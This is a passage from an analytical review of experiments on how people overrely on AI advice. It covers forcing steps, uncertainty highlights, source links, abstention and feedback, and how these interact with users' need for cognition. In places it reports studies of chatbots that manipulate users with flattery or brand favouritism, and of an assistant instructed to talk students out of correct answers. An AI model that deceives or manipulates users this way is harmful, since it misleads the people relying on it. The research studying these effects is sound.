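Some evidence from outside these trials supports the worry about widening gaps. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined how messages about the risks of chatbots affect people looking for health information. The messages brought the trust of people with low AI literacy closer to that of people with high literacy, but only the high-literacy group became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (p = 0.001 for the difference). Higher NFC also had a favourable influence on confidence (p = 0.019), though this was one of ten such tests and would not remain significant after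 correcting for multiple testing. People with high AI literacy seem to have learned more clearly what to do, while the others mainly trusted chatbots less. However, greater confidence does not necessarily mean better judgement, and the messages were much shorter than a course.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers some support for the reply. In an experiment with 704 people, feedback that prompted them to reflect on their own thinking made them hand less work to an AI assistant, and its effect did not vary with NFC. But only about 280 people were in the two groups that show the effect of adding the feedback to AI use. By the earlier calculation, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only a b₃ of about 0.33 or more, so a smaller advantage for people with high NFC could easily have been missed. The feedback also didn't significantly improve how well people's confidence matched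 whether their answers were right.

Chen and Chiu's comparison of lessons only weakly supports the reply, because the apparent advantage of an easier lesson for weak critical thinkers could be due to chance.

The evidence favours practice over reading but doesn't show that practice closes the gap. The French workshop changed the behaviour of whole classes, not just of volunteers, while the Estonian text seems mainly to have made its readers suspicious. The clearest sign of a widening gap is that about a fifth of the students assigned that text hardly read it. Making practice compulsory would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help pupils who attend and then never use what they learned. Xiong's trial may show whether a routine lasts, but not whether it lasts equally well in people who dislike thinking. Even with NFC scores for all 217 students in its main comparison of AI advice, it could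 reliably detect only a very large difference (a b₃ of about 0.38).

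## Making users think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function requires users to take a step, such as giving their own answer first or waiting, before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Users can't ignore it as they can a disclaimer. It also doesn't depend on memory, whereas someone who has completed a course on AI errors may not think of it when an answer appears.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They cite research in which such steps improved doctors' diagnoses more than lessons about reasoning errors did.

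An interface can't force users to think, even if it forces them to act. They can type whatever comes to mind when asked to answer before seeing the AI's answer, or look at their phones during a 30-second wait. So, as with warnings, forcing could help people with a low need for cognition (NFC) most, by giving them a reason to think, or people with a high NFC most, because they are the ones who use the pause. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is usually cited for the second view.

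### The meal experiment

Participants recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. They picked both from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and make the best complete swap 1% of the time.

A simulated AI suggested swaps, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. It was right 75% of the time. In the other cases, it suggested replacing something that contained little carbohydrate instead of the main source.

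Two ordinary versions of the interface showed the suggestion immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing versions, one made participants click a button to see the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them answer first and then revise. A sixth version had no AI. Each participant used two randomly chosen versions and answered 12 scored questions with each. The analysis covers 199 people.

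| | No AI | Ordinary AI | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing made people less likely to follow it (p = 0.003) and more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient. They still did much worse than people who answered the same questions without AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of step works best.

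Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference to how well people did. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also interpret the results as showing that people relied less on correct suggestions.

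From these figures, discrimination (d′) is about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, and the criterion (c) moves from about −0.5 to −0.2. So forcing seems to have made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and also more cautious about accepting any suggestion. If the 5-point loss on correct suggestions is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Even in this experiment, someone who copied every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people with forcing.

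### Who gained from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues asked whether forcing would widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. They measured NFC with four statements from the standard questionnaire, split the participants at the median, and concluded that forcing benefited the high-NFC half more. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong. The last column shows how much more the high-NFC half improved, with a rough standard error.

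| When the AI was wrong | High NFC, ordinary AI | High NFC, forcing | Low NFC, ordinary AI | Low NFC, forcing | Extra gain for high NFC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% | 4 ± 8 |
| AI's wrong choice followed | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% | 7 ± 11 |
| Some other ingredient removed | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% | |
| Best complete swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% | 6 ± 4 |

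Both the high-NFC and low-NFC halves became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, but only the high-NFC half showed a significant fall in overreliance or a significant rise in complete swaps. Buçinca and colleagues based their conclusion on these separate tests. They did not report a test of whether forcing affected the two halves differently, and comparing p-values can't establish that it did.

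The standard errors in the last column were calculated from the published ones, assuming the averages are independent. The same method closely reproduces the published test results within each half, so it is probably about right. By this method, chance could easily explain the difference between the halves in finding the right ingredient (p ≈ 0.6) and in overreliance (p ≈ 0.5). Chance could also explain the difference in complete swaps (p ≈ 0.13), which is slightly smaller if the last figure for the low-NFC half is 7%, as it is in another table in the same paper.

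The experiment doesn't show that the halves gained equally, either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overreliance runs from about 15 points in favour of the low-NFC half to 29 points in favour of the high-NFC half. In relative terms, though, both halves improved by the same amount, following about 26% fewer wrong suggestions with forcing.

The gap between the high-NFC and low-NFC halves is clearest in complete swaps, but these take more than noticing the AI's mistake. After finding the right ingredient, a participant had to choose the best of about ten replacements, and a mistaken AI gave no help with that. With forcing, people in the high-NFC half made the best choice in about 38% of the cases where they had found the right ingredient, compared with about 23% in the low-NFC half. This looks like a difference in skill or effort at the task itself. The high-NFC half also made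 more complete swaps over all the questions, 44% against 23%.

With the ordinary AI, people who enjoy thinking followed more of its wrong suggestions than people who enjoy it less, 77% against 50%. The low-NFC half found the right ingredient only 9% of the time, so its lower figure doesn't reflect greater vigilance. Its members were more likely to make a mistake of their own, by removing an ingredient that was neither the right one nor the AI's choice. Someone who picks ingredients carelessly will often disagree with a wrong AI, and an overreliance score counts that as a success. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 people who had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of their answers, but people who did so slightly less often remained in the sample.

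These other mistakes also make forcing look less useful for the low-NFC half, because forcing can't reduce copying when people weren't copying the AI. Among answers that were either right or copied from the AI, the share of right ones rose by nearly equal amounts, from 9% to 34% in the high-NFC half and from 15% to 41% in the low-NFC half.

The version with a button is harder to interpret because participants could answer without ever looking at the suggestion. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a high NFC opened the chat window less often. If people with a high NFC also clicked the button less often here, they would have followed fewer wrong suggestions because they saw fewer, even if they examined the ones they saw no more closely than others did.

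### Later tests of the claim

Other researchers have treated the finding as established. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites it as one reason to treat NFC as a relevant difference between users. But few experiments have retested it, and their results conflict.

The strongest support comes from an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on decisions about whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the decisions of 373 people, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. This fits the view that people who dislike thinking complete the required step without using it to think about the answer.

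The summary gives no figures for the two groups. Even a simple comparison of two equal groups totalling 373 people could reliably detect only a large difference (a b₃ of about 0.29). Bias may also be harder to catch than an ordinary error, because a recommendation reasonable for one patient can be part of an unfair pattern that appears only across many patients. Thinking harder about each case may not expose that pattern.

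Flagging features of the situation instead of recommending an action may work better there, and it leaves the decision to the user without adding a step. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Participants chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but when it only flagged features of the situation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI.

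In the writing experiment where open-minded people appeared to be worse at judging the AI's work, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making users think. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

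People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who did the what-if exercise accepted the most (p = 0.008 for the difference). Neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, and doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. So the kind of thinking an interface requires seems to matter, and some kinds may have no effect.

The published statistics contradict each other, however. In the raw data, the assumptions group judged the AI's work most accurately and the what-if group least accurately. A model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reverses the order of all four groups. It also reverses the raw finding that people judged sound drafts more accurately than flawed ones. The model probably predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, open-minded people judged the AI's work more accurately, not less, as one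 would expect, and the faint positive link between NFC and accuracy becomes a faint negative one.

Whatever the direction of the model, that link concerns who judged well, not who benefited from the exercises. Ghosh and colleagues measured NFC, but their main results don't include a test of whether it changed the effect of forcing. Average NFC also differed somewhat between the four groups before the experiment began (p = 0.05), which makes small differences between the groups harder to interpret.

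### Does a required step create the gap?

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Federico Cau and Lucio Spano propose that NFC matters mainly when users have to take an extra step. They base this partly on two studies of people making playlists with a music recommender. In the first, people had to open the explanations themselves, and the explanations made people with a low NFC more confident in their playlists and people with a high NFC less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and NFC did not affect how people perceived them.

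Their own experiment had no forced step. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, most of them with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. The AI was right on five of the eight. People with high and low NFC did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how demanding they found the task. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because there was no version with a forced step for comparison. The task may also have been too difficult for enjoyment of thinking to help, which could explain the lack of a difference.

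Other results fit the theory less well. In an earlier experiment by Cau and Spano on job applications, people had to request the explanations, yet NFC made no difference to accuracy or overreliance. Cau and Spano also say a gap appeared without forcing in a nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina, where people with a high NFC learned more from explanations shown without a recommendation. But those participants had to work out for themselves what the explanation implied, which is demanding even without a button or delay.

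The explanation itself may help some people and mislead others. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from 242 people in the loan and job experiments to compare explanations of a particular prediction with summaries of how the AI generally decides. When the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, explanations of the particular prediction made people with a low need for cognition (NFC) less likely to copy the AI and people with a high NFC more likely to do so (p = 0.041 for the difference). Perhaps people who like thinking studied the explanation closely enough for it to persuade them.

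That would reverse the usual claim, but it rests on only 133 decisions, and the reported percentages don't match the statistical model. According to the text, people with a low need for cognition (NFC) copied the wrong answer 28% of the time with a general summary and 11% with a specific explanation. The model's coefficients imply about 81% and 62% for the job task. Both sets of figures show less copying with the specific explanation, but it is unclear how often anyone followed the AI.

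### Lowering the cost of thinking

Vasconcelos and colleagues question the premise that people have to be forced to think. They argue that users weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they would gain by it. Relying on the AI takes no effort, so people will do that unless checking is easy enough or an error matters enough. In this account, a forcing function works by reducing what users save by not thinking, since they have to wait 30 seconds or produce their own answer either way.

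They tested the account in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was harder, but not when it was easy, because people could solve an easy maze about as easily as they could check the explanation. Explanations that were easier to check also reduced overreliance more. People placed a higher monetary value on these explanations, which suggests that they knew which ones saved them effort.

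This account could explain why forcing helps some people and not others. People with a high NFC find thinking less of an effort, or even enjoy it, so a small push might be enough for them, while people with a low NFC would need a larger push or an easier check. But according to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for this difference on the hard mazes and found no evidence that NFC changed the effect of explanations. They suggested that the mazes were so difficult that even people who enjoy thinking relied on the AI.

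A partial explanation combines both approaches by helping users check the answer while leaving them some of the work. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. An AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none, and partial explanations reduced overreliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that partial explanations did better than none but worse than complete ones. If so, the benefit may have come mostly from the help with checking, and withholding part of the explanation may have weakened it.

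Asking users for more effort can also fail to make a warning more effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a browser tool that monitors chatbot conversations and warns users when it detects manipulation, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure.

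This experiment had about 30 people in each group, too few to show that the written response made the warnings less effective, but it gives some reason to doubt that more demanding steps always protect people better. The tool warned about manipulation, not factual mistakes. Recognising the problem did not explain the difference, since 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message themselves.

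### Who minds being forced

The steps that forced people to think made the meal interface seem more complex. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do best with the versions they trusted and liked least. This might be a serious obstacle in a commercial product. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an interviewee who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such steps more readily than consumers. He says consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much it would improve their decisions.

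In the meal experiment, the people who enjoy thinking disliked forcing. On a five-point scale, the high-NFC half's wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56. In the low-NFC half, the wish to use the system rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.86, and trust stayed at 3.93. Judging by the published tests, the gap between the halves in wanting to use the system is about two standard errors, so it is somewhat better supported than any of the gaps in performance, although it is only one of four ratings.

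People who already have their own way of checking answers may find a prescribed step redundant. One of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed preferred to "concentrate on the task without extra steps" and was confident reviewing drafts alone. Six preferred the assumptions exercise, and some of them said it gave them a place to start. This exercise was also the least mentally demanding of the three forcing designs in the main experiment, so an effective step doesn't have to be unpleasant. But users' opinions are an unreliable guide to what works. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination did not clearly improve their judgement.

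Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people with a low NFC, who might benefit more from it and still accept it. The ratings give some support to the idea that they would accept it. But participants were paid for a session of about 15 minutes and couldn't switch to another tool, so their ratings don't show what they would tolerate every day. The greater benefit is untested, because every participant got steps of similar strictness. The psychiatric study suggests that some low-NFC users don't respond to forcing at all, so a stricter step might make them wait longer without making them think more.

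A product would also have to know who has a low NFC. Few people would fill in a questionnaire before using a chatbot, and their behaviour is an imperfect substitute for one. Someone who accepts an answer within seconds may dislike thinking, or may already know that the answer is right. The meal experiment suggests that many people with a high NFC need help too, since this group followed 57% of the wrong suggestions even with forcing.

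Frequent interruptions have drawbacks for everyone. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that forcing can increase uncritical acceptance of AI advice in some settings and cause alert fatigue among physicians. Forcing also takes time. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 of 100 answers and users wait 30 seconds for each answer. If the wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, the average for forcing in the meal experiment, users spend 50 minutes waiting and follow 1.6 fewer wrong answers, which is about half an hour per error avoided.

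Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose using the most effective steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If the system could pick out 20 answers containing 8 of the 10 errors and made users wait only for those, the time spent per error avoided would fall to about 8 minutes. The benefit would depend on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. It would also have to make up for any loss if users became less careful with the other 80 answers, two of which would still be wrong.

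## Feedback and cues that make checking easier

Forcing steps try to overcome people's reluctance to think. The cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes suggests dealing with the reasons for that reluctance instead. In this account, a user checks an answer when the expected gain exceeds the effort:

$$p \times s \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and *s* is the chance that a check would reveal and correct the error. *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *C* is the effort of checking. Need for cognition (NFC) mainly affects *C*, because people who enjoy thinking find checking less of a burden. Designers can make checks quicker, show which answers need them, or make errors matter more, but they can't give users a higher NFC.

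Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 5 are wrong. A user loses an hour to each uncorrected error, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking an answer bothers one user as much as losing 2 minutes and another as much as losing 6. A cue highlights 10 of the answers, including 3 of the 5 wrong ones.

| Answer | Chance of error, as users see it | Expected gain from checking | User who enjoys checking (cost 2 minutes) | User who dislikes it (cost 6 minutes) |
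|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer, no warning | 5% | 2.4 minutes | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Any answer, after a general warning | 10% | 4.8 minutes | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Highlighted answer | 30% | 14.4 minutes | Checks | Checks |
| Answer without a highlight | About 2% | About 1 minute | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

The general warning doubles the suspicion but changes nobody's behaviour, whereas the cue gets both users to check the same 10 answers. The gap between them closes, partly because the first user now makes 90 fewer checks and catches 2 or 3 of the 5 errors instead of 4. Making checking easier may not be enough on its own either, because at half the effort the second user would still have to spend the equivalent of 3 minutes to gain 2.4.

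People don't actually do this calculation, and the checking that Yazan and colleagues recorded looked more like habit. But the inequality shows why a measure can work without relying on people to enjoy thinking, and why it may still fail with those who find checking most tiresome.

### Highlighting doubtful facts

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using a search engine. On the last pair, the AI tended to report the wrong cargo space for one car. 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users, and nobody who received a wrong answer asked again.

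The second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether colour could change that. One group saw the AI's measurements in plain text. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw red but no green. On the hard question, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

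The colours also led people to check selectively. Among participants who opened with a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 in the highlighted groups asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was likely to be wrong. Without highlights, 2 of 19 followed up on either question.

Checking was unusually easy in this experiment, though. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the AI the correct measurements from the second query onwards, so participants only had to ask again. In ordinary use, a chatbot may repeat its mistake. Highlights mostly led to blanket caution in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, who asked participants not to consult outside sources. For a highlight to help, users seem to need a practical way to check what it marks.

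A cue also has to mark the text that needs checking. A model can give a high probability to a false statement, or a low probability to a true statement that it could have worded in many ways. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a programming experiment in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit helped more than highlighting code the model had given a low probability.

The researchers did not test whether low-effort users would benefit as much. They recruited the second sample from a vetted pool of "high-effort workers" and report no comparison by need for cognition in their main results. Even in this group, more than 40% of those who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

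A less precise approach is to describe the kinds of cases in which a model fails. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions with 225 people who judged fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve decisions by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was accurate. Users still have to recognise that a case fits the description, which takes more effort than noticing a red number. The summary of the results doesn't mention NFC.

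### "I'm not sure, but…"

A chatbot can also express doubt in its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some of the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, but this doesn't by itself show that the personal wording is better.

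Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so participants couldn't use the phrase to tell which ones were wrong. It worked more like a disclaimer inside the answer, where it is hard to overlook. A phrase that appeared mostly on wrong answers could help more, but the researchers cite evidence that language models' expressions of doubt are poorly matched to their errors. Reading the phrase takes almost no effort, which should suit people with a low NFC, but the published summary gives no comparison by NFC.

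### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources make an answer easier to check because the user no longer has to search for a page. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table adds discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from the average rates.

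| Answer came with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants' intuitions tended to match the AI's errors. Explanations mainly made people readier to agree with any answer. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and barely changed their overall readiness to agree.

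The best choice depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, participants were most accurate with sources alone (53% correct). If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have done best with both sources and an explanation (74%, compared with 69% for sources alone).

Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. If about a third of those who clicked changed their minds, they could account for the entire 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers. Others may have judged the answer by whether it had links at all. Some wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers without links. A chatbot that attaches irrelevant links to a false answer would badly mislead people who judge answers this way.

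If people with a high NFC open links more often, sources will help them more. Kim and colleagues don't list NFC among the measures they took for each question, so this is a guess.

Users can spot some errors without a link. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself like this. The finding is based on only three explanations, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. They suggest that interfaces could highlight such contradictions so that users don't have to read closely to notice them.

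### Putting search results on the page

Mahjabin Nahar, who led the disclaimer experiment with subtle and glaring fabrications, has since tested whether people benefit from search results they didn't ask for. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of nine AI answers. A third saw only the answers, a third also saw three Google results beside each one, and the rest had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot.

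| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No search results | Results on the page | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaring fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Showing people search results and having them run their own search each lowered their accuracy ratings of fabrications by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and neither lowered their ratings of correct answers. People who were shown results became as sceptical of fabrications as people who had to search, which is encouraging for low-effort users, who may never start a search. However, only people who ran their own search rated correct answers as more accurate than the group without search results did.

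The search results contained a correct answer about nine times in ten, so the benefit may be smaller for obscure questions. Participants rated the AI slightly lower when they had search results (3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 without them), which gives a company some reason not to provide them.

Nahar and colleagues measured NFC, but only as a control variable. People with higher NFC gave lower ratings to glaring fabrications (p = 0.016), but not to subtle ones (p = 0.80). They were more confident in all their ratings, including those where they did no better than others. These results concern who spots errors (b₂ in the earlier model). Nahar and colleagues report no test of whether the benefit of search results depended on NFC (b₃), but the data are public, so the test could still be run. By the earlier formula, it could reliably detect a b₃ of about 0.25, a smaller effect than most of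 the experiments so far could detect.

### An AI that declines to answer

An AI could also withhold its most doubtful answers, which researchers call abstention. If the AI in the earlier example withheld the 10 answers that the cue highlighted, users would see 90 answers with 2 errors. This protection wouldn't depend on users' vigilance. But users would lose 7 correct answers and have to find all 10 answers elsewhere or do without.

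Withholding advice on some decisions may also affect how people treat an AI's advice on others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest $5,000. Each time, they chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their choice. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, while the other always received advice. The researchers compared the groups on the last two decisions, where both received advice.

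| Participants | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their financial expertise highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention had a more positive effect on self-rated experts than on the others (p = 0.016). The others showed a small fall, which could be due to chance. Experts who received constant advice grew less willing to take it over time, and abstention seems to have prevented this. Experts also found the AI less mentally demanding when it sometimes gave no advice, while the others noticed no difference.

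All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was harmless. If the AI had sometimes erred, the same change could have meant more overreliance. The AI also withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it gave advice only when this would be valuable. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an AI withholds advice, but not whether withholding it at the right times protects them from errors.

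Wolczynski and colleagues measured need for cognition (NFC) with three statements but reported no result for it. People who dislike thinking might be relieved, as the self-rated experts were, to have less advice to evaluate, or they might be annoyed at having to decide alone.

### Paying people and telling them the answer

The measures so far make checking easier or remove the need for it. Shaw and Nave's Study 3 instead increased the gain from checking. Its 450 participants solved the same kind of puzzles as in their other studies. Some received payment for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

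| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Criterion, c | −1.00 | −0.81 |

Few tested measures have done this much to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People rejected more wrong answers and also accepted slightly more right ones, so they weren't just more suspicious. The approach suits these puzzles because anyone can check the answers by reasoning, which isn't possible with a made-up birthday.

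Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the effect of each is unknown. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice. In the three studies combined, people with higher NFC were better at overriding wrong answers, but that doesn't show whether payment and feedback helped them more than they helped other people.

Feedback without payment gave a less encouraging result in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the third experiment, students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then revisited five of them with an AI assistant. About half of the 420 students used GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued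 against a correct answer that the student had given with about 95% confidence.

| Gave up the right answer in the fifth conversation | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't distinguish a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, as the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback they did, but the 67% is also how often they accepted a false answer. Students who had seen the assistant proved right four times were more likely to give up a correct answer for its false one than students who had received no feedback. They had learned how far to trust the assistant in general, which did not help them recognise the one time it was wrong. Since current chatbots are mostly right, feedback on their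 answers will usually teach people to trust them. That is sensible on average, but it makes people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

Feedback also worked less well when people were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, which used questions participants had felt least sure about, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants. People are most likely to ask a chatbot questions like these.

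Participants were told that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asked to think critically. Despite this general warning, the assistant that was always wrong talked 48% of students out of a correct answer. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

Across the first three experiments, NFC best predicted resistance among the ten traits in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Each additional standard deviation of NFC lowered the assistant's success by 3.9 percentage points (p = 0.054 after correction for the number of traits). People's self-rated knowledge of the subject made no clear difference. The effect of NFC is small compared with the 46-point gap that feedback produced between the two assistants. The NFC estimate also combines true and false claims, so people with high NFC may have been harder to persuade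 of anything.

Jones and colleagues did not test whether feedback helped people with low NFC less than people with high NFC. Their data are public, so others could test this, but only about 100 students in the third experiment talked to the assistant that was always wrong. With so few students, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 28 percentage points per standard deviation of NFC.

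Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or never. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may not learn for years whether it was good, and even then can't know how another choice would have turned out. An employer could check a sample of AI-assisted work and tell staff what it found, but a person using a chatbot at home usually has nobody to check the chatbot's answers for them.

### Interfaces that adapt to the user

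If different people need different help, an interface could adapt to each user. After the meal experiment, Buçinca and other colleagues built a system that chose what support to give for each decision, such as a recommendation, an explanation alone or no help. Its choice depended partly on the person's NFC and the AI's uncertainty. It had learned what support worked well from records of earlier decisions, using a method called offline reinforcement learning. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who used the version trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who received other kinds of support.

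This shows that adapting support can work, but it doesn't show that adapting it to NFC helps. The system responded to several things at once, and responding to the AI's uncertainty alone could account for much of the benefit. It is also unclear what support users with low NFC should get, because the evidence that they gain less from forcing steps is weak.

Wolczynski and colleagues similarly propose using a short questionnaire to identify confident users, who would get an AI that sometimes abstains from giving advice, while other users would always get advice. But confidence was a poor guide to skill in their experiment. On the middle four decisions, self-rated experts and other participants both chose a suitable option about 73% of the time before seeing any advice. Giving confident users less advice would therefore withhold it from many people who needed it.

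Any such system will also misjudge some users. Suppose half of 100 users have low NFC and the system classifies 70% of each group correctly. Then 15 people with low NFC miss the extra help, and 15 with high NFC get steps they don't need and may dislike. Even correctly classified users may sometimes need different support, since someone who enjoys thinking may be exhausted or in a hurry.

Profiling raises a different objection, because a record of which customers dislike thinking would be valuable to anyone selling to them. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that these customers are slightly easier to persuade. The company that holds the record might also profit from the sales. Users could reasonably refuse to fill in the questionnaire, but they would lose that choice if a system inferred their NFC from their behaviour.

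An interface can avoid most of these problems by adapting to the answer instead of the person. Highlights on doubtful facts, or a forcing step that appears only when the AI is unsure, work without information about the reader. They will sometimes be wrong too, but a misplaced highlight affects only one answer, unlike a wrong label on a person, which affects every answer they receive until someone corrects it.

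## Does oversight that relies on vigilance fail low-effort users?

*Vigilance-based oversight* is any safeguard that works only if the user notices and corrects the AI's errors. A chatbot disclaimer is one example, because the company leaves each reader to find the wrong answers. Another is a requirement that a benefits clerk approve an AI system's recommendation to grant or refuse each claim. If the clerk approves every recommendation without reading it, the office formally has human oversight, but nobody checks for errors.

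A chatbot user who misses an error usually suffers the consequences, but when a clerk misses one, the claimant suffers them and can't choose a more careful clerk.

### Vigilance in European law

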